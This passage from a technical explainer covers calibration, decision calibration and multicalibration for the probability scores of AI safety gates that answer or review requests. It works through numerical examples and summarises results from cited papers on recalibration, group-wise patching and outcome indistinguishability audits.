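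The gate's swap regret is still zero, because it takes the same action for every request. Decision calibration also guarantees that trusting the score is the best worst-case policy for an operator who knows only that the average score in each action region is right, as Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. In every situation consistent with that knowledge, the gate's true loss equals its forecast loss. In one of those situations, every individual score is right and no other rule can do better, so no other rule can have a lower worst-case loss. In the example, reviewing the 10,000 requests would increase the loss by 4,550 if the true frequency were 0.00545. Since the true frequency is 0.05, reviewing them would reduce the loss by 40,000. To find out which frequency is right, the operator needs labels for requests with that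 score.

An operator who knows even less about the score may have to act more cautiously. If only the averages within certain bins are reliable, the worst-case rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses each bin's average score to choose an action. With bins of width 0.1, it would treat scores of 0.09 and 0.001 the same. A gate with a threshold of 0.01 therefore needs a bin edge at that value.

They tested a cautious rule of this general type on bicycle rentals and house prices, using a weak form of calibration that some networks acquire from ordinary training. For bicycles, the cautious rule had an average payoff of 0.463 on normal test data, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecasts. When they altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting rule as much as the weak calibration allowed, the cautious rule averaged 0.412 and the trusting rule 0.393. The house price results had the same pattern, with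 a small loss from caution on normal data and a small gain on the altered outcomes.

### From one gate to every loss

Checking action regions is enough to forecast the loss of one known gate. An operator who may later move the thresholds needs more. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose checking every interval of scores:

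cutoff calibration error = max over intervals I of |E[(y − p) · 1{p in I}]|

Each interval is weighted by its share of the cases, so a large gap in a rarely used range adds little. After the correction in the example, the interval that contains only the score 0.00545 has an error of 0.00045. The cutoff calibration error therefore detects the mistake that averages out over the whole answer region.

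Rossellini and colleagues prove a guarantee for decisions between two actions at any threshold τ, where a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ. The average loss from trusting the score exceeds the loss after the best monotone rewriting of the score by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone rewriting never reverses the order of two scores, and moving a threshold has the same effect as such a rewriting. In the example, the losses for choosing between answering and reviewing are 100 times as large, so the bound is about 89,000 for the million requests, well above the actual saving of 40,000.

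*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a simpler measure that checks only the set of cases below each possible threshold. It is within a constant factor of the measure that checks every interval. Each interval is the difference between two of these sets, so its error is at most twice the largest error for a single set.

Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by noting that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. But a non-monotone rule could make sense in a safety gate. If attackers learn to disguise harmful requests so that a probe gives them very low scores, the best rule might be to review the requests with the lowest scores and answer some with higher scores. Bairaktari and colleagues also object that the restriction narrows what calibration means for decision makers. For a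 gate with K actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, cutoff calibration error still bounds the full swap regret, but the bound is larger, at 2K times the error. This bound comes from adding up the largest possible gain in each of the K action regions.

A cutoff calibration error of exactly zero implies full calibration, because an interval can shrink to a single score. But a small cutoff calibration error doesn't imply a small ECE. Suppose a score takes 100 equally common values between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true frequencies are alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the score. ECE is 0.1, but the errors in any interval cancel except for at most one, so the cutoff calibration error is only 0.001. A user who treated each value separately could still exploit the errors.

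Full calibration removes even that possibility, and it does so for every loss function, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes.

The table gives the error at each level of detail for the example with 1,000,000 requests. The last column shows what happens if the operator corrects each score separately, to 0.001 and 0.05.

| Where harm must match the scores | What the guarantee covers | Original scores | After adding 0.00045 to every score | After correcting each score |
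|---|---|---|---|---|
| In each action region | one known gate | 0.00045 | 0 | 0 |
| In every interval of scores | any threshold | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0 |
| At every score | every loss | 0.00045 | 0.00089 | 0 |

Only the last correction changes the gate's actions. It sends the 10,000 requests to review and reduces the true loss from 149,000 to 109,000. An operator could get the same result with a check between the first two levels that splits the answer region at a score such as 0.003 and corrects each part separately.

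A score can fail all these checks even when it is extremely close to a calibrated one. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, 75 percent of cases are positive, so a constant score of 0.75 is calibrated. If the score is instead very slightly lower for every positive case and very slightly higher for every negative one, a threshold at 0.75 gets every case wrong.

### Recalibrating for decisions

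Zhao and colleagues also provide an algorithm that changes an existing model's predictions until they are decision calibrated for every loss with K actions. It repeats four steps:

1. Among all the ways in which a loss could divide the predictions into K action regions, find the division with the largest total error.
2. In each region, calculate the average difference between outcomes and predictions.
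3. Add that difference to every prediction in the region, keeping the results within the range of valid probabilities.
4. Search again, and stop once the largest total error is below a chosen tolerance ε.

For one known gate, the thresholds already define the regions, so no search is needed. The correction of 0.00045 in the example was one round of steps 2 and 3. Several rounds may still be needed, because a correction can move scores across a threshold. If some requests had a score of 0.0098, adding 0.00045 would move them from answer to review and change the average in both regions.

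Each round reduces the mean squared error of the predictions. Since this error can't fall below zero, the algorithm must stop, and Zhao and colleagues show that it does so after at most a constant multiple of K/ε² rounds. A model that always predicts the base rate is also decision calibrated, but the algorithm can't turn an informative model with lower squared error into that one, because it never increases the error.

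The search in step 1 is difficult in practice because a tiny change in a boundary may move many predictions at once or none. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones, so each prediction belongs partly to several regions. They can then search by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

Common recalibration methods differ in which of these guarantees they provide. Isotonic regression replaces scores with a non-decreasing step function fitted to the labels, and Rossellini and colleagues prove an upper bound on its cutoff calibration error that holds for any data distribution. They also construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves a substantial error no matter how many labels it uses, because its S-shaped curve can't fit every relation between score and frequency.

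Recalibration can change many of a gate's actions. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) studies a gate for image generators that allows, flags or intervenes. Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression changed up to about 17 percent of the gate's actions. The effect was largest at thresholds of roughly 0.45 to 0.60, where many scores lay close to the threshold. These figures count changed actions and don't measure regret, so they can't show whether the new actions were better.

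### Skin lesions and ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues first tested their algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. They trained a network to about 90 percent accuracy, recalibrated it on about 15 percent of the images and tested the result on another 10 percent. In one example, a hospital chooses whether to treat a lesion, with a high loss for missing a malignant one and a moderate loss for treating a harmless one. The true loss was usually much greater than the forecast before recalibration and almost matched it afterwards.

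They then drew 500 random loss functions with three actions and measured the gap between forecast and true loss, relative to the size of the loss. All the methods started from temperature scaling. About five rounds of decision recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap more than Dirichlet calibration, which fits a more flexible transformation of all the class probabilities. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions, the algorithm began to overfit the recalibration data sooner than with three.

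The decisions improved only slightly, and the rare-harm example helps explain why. Correcting the average in a region always improves the forecast, but it changes an action only if a prediction crosses a boundary between actions.

The second test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. Decision recalibration reduced the gap in every case. With 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller, and the algorithm needed more rounds and overfitted more. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 categories but was far worse with 1,000. On average, decision recalibration raised accuracy by 0.30 percentage points and lowered squared error by 0.0017.

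These results are good evidence that the method produces reliable loss forecasts for many users at once, but weaker evidence about safety gates. The random losses came from a normal distribution, so few of them would resemble a loss in which one rare error is twenty times as bad as another.

### Several kinds of harm

The running example has two outcomes, but a real gate may distinguish between cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and other harms. The score is then a list of probabilities, one for each class, and full calibration requires that, for every list the model can produce, the classes occur at the listed frequencies. Even if the model rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, there are 101 possible lists for two classes, 5,151 for three and about 1.7 billion for seven. With seven classes, most lists would never appear in a labelled sample.

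A gate with three actions has only three action regions. With seven classes, the operator of one known gate has to check seven averages in each region, or 21 numbers. To cover every loss with three actions, the averages must be right for every possible division into three regions. Zhao and colleagues show that this is feasible, because the boundaries between regions are flat surfaces and a limited number of them can't fit arbitrary patterns in the data. The number of labels needed grows polynomially with the number of classes and actions, instead of exponentially with the number of classes.

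Even with only two actions, however, finding the worst division takes time that grows exponentially with the number of classes, as Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) point out in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*. An operator with one known gate doesn't need this search, but operators who must serve many unknown users do, which is why Zhao and colleagues use approximate boundaries.

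Hegazy and colleagues propose an alternative that scales better. For a given payoff function, they compare the payoff the user expects from each prediction with the payoff the user receives. They do this on every interval of expected payoffs and report the largest weighted gap. This is in effect cutoff calibration applied to payoffs, and it needs only one dimension however many classes there are. It would detect the problem in the corrected rare-harm example, where the expected losses from answering are 0.145 and 0.545 per request but the true losses are 0.10 and 5. The measure mainly tests whether users can trust the payoffs they expect, and a low value doesn't guarantee that their actions are the best available.

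One score can also serve several gates. Kiyani and colleagues show that if the score's averages are right in the action regions of all the operators' gates, trusting the score is the best worst-case policy for each operator. A company that uses the same probe in a consumer product and an API, with different losses for each, could check both sets of regions and keep a single score.

### Graded harm and downstream swap regret

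The formula for a known gate requires the loss to be linear in the outcome, which is always true if the outcome is 0 or 1. The formula may fail if reviewers rate the severity of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the loss from answering is 100 times the square of the severity. If every request has a severity of 0.1, the average loss is 1. If one request in ten has a severity of 1 and the rest have 0, the average severity is still 0.1 but the average loss is 10. A perfectly accurate forecast of average severity would be the same in both cases.

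One solution is to predict the average of the squared severity as well, since the loss is linear in that quantity. Tang and colleagues generalise this idea to losses that require a long or even infinite list of such quantities. They prove that with sharp thresholds, the number of labels needed just to check decision calibration can grow with the length of the list. If users instead respond gradually, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β · predicted loss), the number of labels needed depends on the number of actions and the tolerance, but not on the length of the list.

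A gradual response is awkward for a safety gate because it makes the gate's actions partly random. Suppose the losses of the running example are divided by 100 and β is 100. A request with a harm probability of 0.03, which the original gate would always review, would then get an answer about 12 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues bound the extra loss from this randomness by (log K + 1)/β. For three actions, the bound is about 0.021, or 2.1 per request on the original scale, which is more than the loss from reviewing everything. A much larger β would reduce the bound but bring the gate closer to the sharp thresholds that caused the difficulty.

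Lu and colleagues extend the guarantee of low swap regret to nonlinear losses. Their forecasts must be accurate for the loss of every available action, within each group of cases where the user takes the same action. Forecasting only the loss of the chosen action would not reveal that another action was better. Their algorithm makes predictions one round at a time and works even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. This suits a gate under attack, but the algorithm learns the true outcome after every round, while a gate's operator usually learns it for only a small fraction of requests.

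## How does multicalibration protect particular groups of cases?

Suppose that 100,000 requests, not all in the same language, each have a score of 0.008 and that 800 of them are harmful. Taken over all the requests, the score is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE, its cutoff calibration error and its error in each action region are all zero. The gate in the running example answers every request, and the loss is 80,000, exactly as forecast.

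| Language | Requests | Harmful | Harm rate | Loss if answered | Loss if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 360 | 0.004 | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Another language | 10,000 | 440 | 0.044 | 44,000 | 10,000 |

Reviewing every request in the other language would save 34,000. A check that uses only scores and outcomes can't reveal this, because every request has the same score. The operator has to compare scores with outcomes separately for each language.

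A language model's calibration varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that confidence is best calibrated at the final layer in English, but at somewhat earlier layers in nearly all other languages. This is probably because the training data that shapes the final layer is mostly English.

### Calibration inside each group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to prevent this kind of error. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

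E[y | p, case in g] = p

for every group g in the collection and every score p that occurs in it. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is the whole population.

Concern about discrimination motivated multicalibration. A lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the score is calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who would repay. If the collection includes a group made up of those members, a multicalibrated score has to be calibrated for them too.

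A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score in each group match the group's harm rate:

E[y − p | case in g] = 0

Multiaccuracy is enough to expose the problem in the two-language example, since the average score is 0.008 in both languages but the harm rate is 0.004 in one and 0.044 in the other. But multiaccuracy can miss errors that cancel across different scores. Suppose there are another 10,000 requests in the other language, with a score of 0.05 and a harm rate of 0.014. The average score and the harm rate for all 20,000 requests in that language are now both 0.029, so multiaccuracy holds for the language. The gate still answers the 10,000 requests scored 0.008 and loses the same 34,000.

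### Which groups can be in the collection?

Groups may overlap. A single request can be in another language, concern chemistry and come from a new account. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider large collections of groups, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. An operator could recalibrate disjoint groups separately, but when groups overlap, correcting the scores in one changes scores in the others. Calibration for chemistry requests and for requests in a particular language doesn't guarantee calibration for chemistry requests in that language, unless the collection includes that combination.

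A group can't be defined by the outcome, because the outcome is still unknown when the gate acts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for two cities over ten days. One city has a forecast of 0.8 every day and gets eight rainy days, while the other has a forecast of 0.2 every day and gets two. The mayor of the rainy city complains that its sunny days had much gloomier forecasts than the other city's. That is true, but nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. Requiring calibration on "the sunny days" would mean requiring calibration by true class, which even a perfectly calibrated score can fail.

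Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that an imperfect predictor is never calibrated on the group of cases it gets wrong. Multicalibration for that group could require a perfect predictor.

Adding groups makes the guarantee stronger. If each case were its own group, a multicalibrated score would have to equal the true probability of every case, which no one can learn from a small labelled sample. The choice of groups is therefore a compromise between covering every group the operator wants to protect and having enough labelled cases to calibrate the score on each one.

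### Weaker protection for small groups

With limited data, a score can only be approximately multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let the score and the frequency differ by up to α in each group, and they exempt up to a fraction α of the group's cases from this limit. Their guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size, and lowering that minimum requires more labels.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a definition that includes small groups but protects them less. They require that

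average squared gap in group g < α / (share of cases in g)

With α = 0.0001, the typical gap can be up to 0.01 for a group that contains every case, 0.032 for a group with 10 percent of cases, and 0.1 for a group with 1 percent. The last gap is ten times the running example's threshold for answering.

The tolerance α can easily be too loose, as the two-language score shows. In the other language, the squared gap is 0.036², or about 0.0013, and the group's share is 0.1, so their product is about 0.00013. With α set to 0.0002, the score counts as approximately multicalibrated even though it causes an avoidable loss of 34,000. For a gate with a threshold near zero, α must be small enough to rule out gaps of about the size of the threshold in the smallest group that matters.

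### The patching algorithm

The standard way to achieve multicalibration is to start with an existing score and correct it repeatedly. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For every group and every score that occurs in it, calculate the gap between the harm rate and the score. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all cases that are in the group and have that score.
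2. Find the group and score with the largest result.
3. Change the score of those cases to their observed harm rate.
4. Stop when the weighted squared gaps in each group add up to no more than α.

In the two-language example, the weighted squared gap is 0.1 × 0.036² = 0.0001296 for the other language and 0.9 × 0.004² = 0.0000144 for English. If α is 0.000005, the algorithm makes two patches.

| | English score | Other-language score | Mean squared error | Forecast loss | True loss |
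|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007936 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| After patching the other language | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.007806 | 82,000 | 46,000 |
| After patching English | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.007792 | 46,000 | 46,000 |

The patch for the other language sends its 10,000 requests to review and saves the 34,000. It also breaks the overall calibration, because the requests still scored 0.008 are now all in English and have a harm rate of 0.004. The patch for English makes the forecast loss correct again without changing any actions.

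Overlapping groups can require more patches. Suppose the collection also includes all chemistry requests, of which 9,000 are in English, with a harm rate of 0.004, and 1,000 are in the other language, with a harm rate of 0.134. The algorithm still patches the other language first. The 1,000 chemistry requests in that language then have a score of 0.044, and their weighted squared gap of 0.000081 is the largest remaining, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.134. The other 9,000 requests in that language still have a score of 0.044, but their harm rate is only 0.034, so they need another patch. English needs one too. After four patches every score is correct. The score for chemistry requests in the other language happens to be correct in this example, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because they were not a group in the collection.

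### Why the algorithm stops

If cases with a score of v have a harm rate of u, their mean squared error is

u(1 − u) + (v − u)²

A patch changes v to u, which removes the second term, so the error over all cases falls by exactly the weighted squared gap that the algorithm used to choose the patch. In the table, the error falls by 0.0001296 and then by 0.0000144, apart from rounding.

As in decision recalibration, the algorithm must stop if each patch lowers the error by at least some fixed amount. The algorithm ensures this by rounding scores to a grid, which keeps the error in a group from spreading over an unlimited number of tiny patches. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds for a grid of about 1/α points. However, rounding can affect a gate. On a grid with steps of 0.01, a score of 0.008 becomes 0.01, the threshold between answering and reviewing.

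Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude from a similar argument that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. If patching changes the scores a lot, the new scores must be closer to the true probabilities. But when harm is rare, squared error is a poor measure of how much patching helps a gate. In the example, patching lowers the squared error by less than 2 percent and the true loss by more than 40 percent.

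The search for the worst group can take a long time. An algorithm can check a short list of groups one by one, but there may be too many combinations of attributes to list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration in that case is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance when some rule in a given class does so. For many classes of rules, computer scientists believe this problem has no efficient solution.

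### When a gap is only noise

So far the example has used true harm rates, but an operator has to estimate them from labelled cases. Suppose a group has 100 labelled requests with a score of 0.008, and three of them are harmful. The observed rate of 0.03 would lead the algorithm to move the whole group from answer to review. But if the score is right, about one such group in twenty will contain three or more harmful requests by chance. With hundreds of small groups, the algorithm will change many scores that were already right.

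*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this. It divides each group's cutoff calibration error by the standard deviation that random outcomes would produce if the scores were right, and reports the group with the largest result. With labels for all 100,000 requests in the two-language example, the gap is about 40 standard deviations for the other language and 13 for English. For the group of 100, the gap of 0.022 is more than five times the gap for English but only 2.5 standard deviations. In the paper's experiments, the measure was noisy without this adjustment.

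### The first use with language models

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to the confidence of language models. They tested four models, including Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions. They computed an initial score by asking each model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". This score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, not that it is harmful.

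Earlier work on multicalibration mostly used tables with columns such as age or sex, which prompts don't have, so Detommaso and colleagues formed groups in other ways. They converted prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and clustered similar ones. They also asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The answers give groups that people can understand, but asking the questions slows down a deployed system. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) later added groups based on a model's written reasoning, which lowered squared error by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with grouping by topic alone.

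Because the standard algorithm overfitted, Detommaso and colleagues made three changes. Their version patches all of a group's scores on one side of a cutoff, so each patch uses more labels. It fits an adjustment of the same form as Platt scaling to those scores, instead of giving them all a single new value. It also stops when the error on held-out cases no longer falls, or when the next patch would affect too few cases.

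The table shows squared error on two of the question sets and the average squared calibration gap in two subjects from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. All figures are averages over the models.

| Method | Uses groups | Squared error, MMLU | Squared error, TruthfulQA | Gap in law | Gap in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.126 | 0.149 |
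| Histogram binning (observed rate in each score bin) | no | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Platt-style scaling | no | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Multiaccuracy by regression | yes | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Standard patching | yes | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Modified patching | yes | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

Standard patching had a higher squared error than simple histogram binning on all six question sets. The modified version did much better and had the smallest gap in 10 of the 16 MMLU subjects. But its squared error was at most 0.005 lower than that of Platt-style scaling, which ignores groups. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors that all the groups shared. Multiaccuracy did about as well as modified patching on squared error.

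These models are now old. Detommaso and colleagues also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover prompts written to defeat the score. A safety gate has to be designed for such prompts.

### Is patching necessary?

Hansen and colleagues tested whether multicalibration algorithms improve on ordinary training. They ran the algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two language datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They measured the calibration error of the worst group with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

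| Model and task | No correction | Isotonic regression | Standard patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier), medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT (a small language model), toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56 (a neural network), product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

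On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated in each group. Multicalibration algorithms did not significantly improve simple neural networks on this data. They helped models with poor overall calibration, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much without using groups. On the larger language and image datasets, standard patching reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, but isotonic regression did better on toxic comments, the task closest to a moderation gate.

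Patching requires labelled data that could otherwise be used to train the model. In one test on mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when 40 percent of the training data went to patching, but accuracy was highest with only 10 percent. Reusing the training data for patching often made the worst group's error larger. The results also depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and many settings gave no improvement over the original model.

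Isotonic regression can't solve the two-language problem, however much data is used to fit it, because it gives every request with a score of 0.008 the same new score, regardless of language. It can reduce the worst group's error only when that group shares its errors with other cases. Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that such shared errors are common on standard datasets, but they don't show that a particular gate has them.

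### Newer algorithms

More recent methods reduce overfitting by avoiding repeated rounding. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, explain that the standard algorithms round scores into buckets at every step, and that a bucket with too few cases gives unreliable corrections. They prove that an algorithm can instead use the previous score as an ordinary input to each new correction and round only once, at the end. This approach still needs labels, because the corrections have to come from a richer class of models.

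Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, use a single correction of this kind. They fit many small decision trees, each with at most two levels of splits, to the original score and the group memberships. A tree can then correct the scores of only some cases, such as requests in one language that score above 0.005. Their proof of multicalibration assumes that fitting the trees a second time would barely reduce the squared error, which was true on the data they tested. Replying directly to Hansen and colleagues, they report that ordinary training often wasn't enough for multicalibration on their tabular, image and comment-toxicity data. Their method matched or beat the older multicalibration algorithms.

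*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The method fits decision trees over several rounds, using the latest score as an input each time, and stops when the error on held-out cases rises. If the first round raises that error, the method keeps the original score. The operator names features, such as age or country, but doesn't need to define groups.

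MCGrad also has a safeguard that matters for rare harms. A small sample of the lowest-scoring cases will often contain no positive cases, so an algorithm can appear to improve by lowering those scores almost to zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring the sum of p(1 − p), where p is a case's score, to reach a minimum in each branch of a tree, 20 by default. A branch therefore needs 80 cases if their scores are all 0.5, and about 2,500 if they are all 0.008.

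Tax and colleagues compared four methods on 11 tabular datasets, starting from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The table shows the average reduction in the worst group's error, which they measured the same way Guy and colleagues did.

| Method | Groups specified in advance | Many groups generated from the features |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Method of Jin and colleagues | 51% | 11.9% |
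| Standard patching | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

All three multicalibration methods did better than isotonic regression for groups specified in advance, but only MCGrad had a large advantage for the much larger set of generated groups. On the smallest dataset, the medical visits that Hansen and colleagues also used, the original model showed little sign of miscalibration and MCGrad improved it by only 2.8 percent. Several of the other datasets have more than a million cases, which makes smaller errors detectable.

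In live tests at Meta, MCGrad also beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, as judged by each model's usual performance measure rather than its calibration within groups. Together, these results answer much of the objection about overfitting, but they don't show that every score needs a correction for each group.

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. For a gate, that depends on the scores at which the errors occur. On toxic comments, isotonic regression left an error of 0.032 in the worst group. At scores just below 0.01, an error of that size could do almost as much harm as the gap of 0.036 in the two-language example.

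## What does outcome indistinguishability add?

Multicalibration compares scores with outcomes within each group on a list. An auditor may have questions that don't fit that form, such as whether a harmful request would have scored higher in English. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a guarantee for audit questions in general. It starts from the question of what a probability means for an event that happens only once. A patient either survives for five years or doesn't, and nobody can rerun the patient's life to measure a frequency. The paper treats each score as a probability for generating an outcome, and requires that an auditor be unable to tell the generated outcomes from the real ones.

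### The audit

The auditor receives a case x together with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, y, or a simulated one, ŷ, which is 1 with probability p. The auditor then applies a distinguisher, a test that returns yes or no. Its distinguishing advantage is

advantage of A = | P[A(x, y) = yes] − P[A(x, ŷ) = yes] |

A score is outcome indistinguishable for a collection of tests, with tolerance ε, if no test in the collection has an advantage above ε.

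In the two-language example, all 100,000 requests have a score of 0.008, and 440 of the 10,000 requests in the other language are harmful. The test "is the request in the other language, scored under 0.01, and harmful?" returns yes for 440 requests with real outcomes and about 80 with simulated outcomes, since 10,000 × 0.008 = 80. Its advantage is 360/100,000, or 0.0036. The simpler test "is the request harmful?" returns yes for 800 requests in both cases, so it has no advantage. The auditor can find the expected simulated counts by adding up the scores of the relevant requests, without running a simulation.

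An advantage of 0.0036 on a single request can become large over many requests. In a random sample of 10,000 labelled requests, the auditor would expect 44 yes answers from real outcomes and 8 from simulated ones, and could nearly always tell the two apart. Dwork and colleagues show that looking at m cases together can multiply the largest advantage by at most m. The tolerance ε therefore has to be very small when harm is rare. If ε were 0.005, the score in this example would pass the test despite an avoidable loss of 34,000.

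The auditor compares how often a distinguisher answers yes on real outcomes with how often it answers yes on simulated ones. A higher rate on the simulated outcomes is as bad as a lower one, so neither yes nor no is the right answer. Tests in the older forecasting literature instead check whether forecasts are reasonable, and a forecaster wants to pass them as often as possible.

If A is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the advantage has a familiar form:

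advantage of A = | E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) · (y − p)] |

This is the formula for the forecast error of a known gate, except that the difference between two answers replaces the difference between two losses. The question "Did the gate answer this request, and was it harmful?" is a distinguisher, and its advantage is the size of the error in the answer region.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four kinds of audit by how much the auditor can learn about the predictor, the program that produces the scores. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries each test makes, and d is the length of a case's description. The last column leaves out constant factors, including those in the exponents.

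| Level | What the auditor sees besides the case and an outcome | Corresponding guarantee | Predictor size that is always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Sample access | the score of that case | multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | the scores of any other cases the auditor submits | stronger than multicalibration | s · q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | the predictor's full program | at least as strong as oracle access | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

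A typical test without access to scores returns yes when the case is in group g and the outcome is harmful. Its advantage is the gap between the group's average score and harm rate, multiplied by the group's share of cases. If the advantage is zero for every group, the score is multiaccurate. Conversely, any test that uses only the case and the outcome defines two groups: the cases for which it returns yes if the outcome is harmful, and those for which it returns yes if the outcome is harmless. If the average score equals the harm rate in both groups, the test has no advantage.

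The argument for multicalibration also treats "the cases in g with score v" as a group, for any group g and score v. Multicalibration is therefore multiaccuracy for all these smaller groups. Only an auditor who sees the scores can pick them out.

The last section added another 10,000 requests in the other language to the two-language example. Each was scored 0.05, and their harm rate was 0.014. The answer to "is the request in the other language, and harmful?" is now yes for 580 requests with real outcomes and 580 with simulated ones. Adding "and scored 0.008" to the question changes the counts to 440 with real outcomes and 80 with simulated ones.

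Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe ordinary calibration as the case of this scheme in which the auditor sees only the score and the outcome.

### What queries and code would add

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests in the other language would score above 0.80 if translated into English, and that 180 of those 200 are harmful. An auditor with oracle access can test how many requests are harmful and have a translation that scores above 0.80. The expected count is 180 with real outcomes and 1.6 with simulated ones. This would show that the predictor detects the harm in English but not in the other language. An auditor with only a log of past scores can't run this test, because the log doesn't include the translations.

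Queries are valuable because they let an auditor follow up on a particular case. Suppose an auditor can query the predictor freely at first, but has only a short summary of the results when the sampled cases arrive. Dwork and colleagues prove that this auditor can do no more than one with sample access and a larger collection of tests. A company that lets auditors query its classifier for a week and then sends them a log has therefore given them much less than continuing access.

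An auditor who can also read the program's code might find a branch that ordinary queries would be unlikely to trigger, such as one that lowers the score whenever an unusual phrase appears. The auditor could then look at the outcomes of requests with that phrase.

Guaranteeing that a score passes all such tests can require an extremely large predictor. The construction of Dwork and colleagues resembles the patching algorithm, except that each round corrects an error revealed by a test whose advantage is above ε. It takes up to about 1/ε² rounds. With sample access, each round adds one test of size s to the predictor, so the predictor grows by about s. With oracle access, the test makes q queries to the previous predictor. The new predictor must include a copy of the old one for each query, so its size is multiplied by about q in each round.

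Ruling out an advantage of 0.0036 might require an ε of 0.003, which makes 1/ε² about 111,000. A predictor that doubled in size that many times could never be built, even with two queries per test. These are worst-case limits, and a particular gate might need far less. Still, a safety auditor can use queries to search for faults even if the operator can't promise there are none, and this search is the more realistic use of the two stronger levels.

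### The hardness assumption

Dwork and colleagues also tried to show that the heavy computation is unavoidable. Their main lower bound relies on the difficulty of counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that are all joined to one another. Checking every set of k points among n takes about n^k steps, and they assume that any method of counting k-cliques needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

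In the proof, the outcomes encode counts of larger and larger cliques. To check the number of 4-cliques, a test uses the predictor to count the triangles among each point's neighbours, adds up the results and divides by four. The test itself takes only about n³ steps because the predictor counts the triangles. The next test checks 5-cliques in the same way, and so on. A predictor that passes all the tests up to size k must in effect be able to count k-cliques, so under the assumption its running time has an exponent proportional to k. The tolerance in this result is 1/(100k).

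In 2020 the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) supported the assumption. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Earlier work had shown that a much faster way to count cliques would refute the counting version of ETH. But OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, so the counting version is false too and no longer supports the lower bound.

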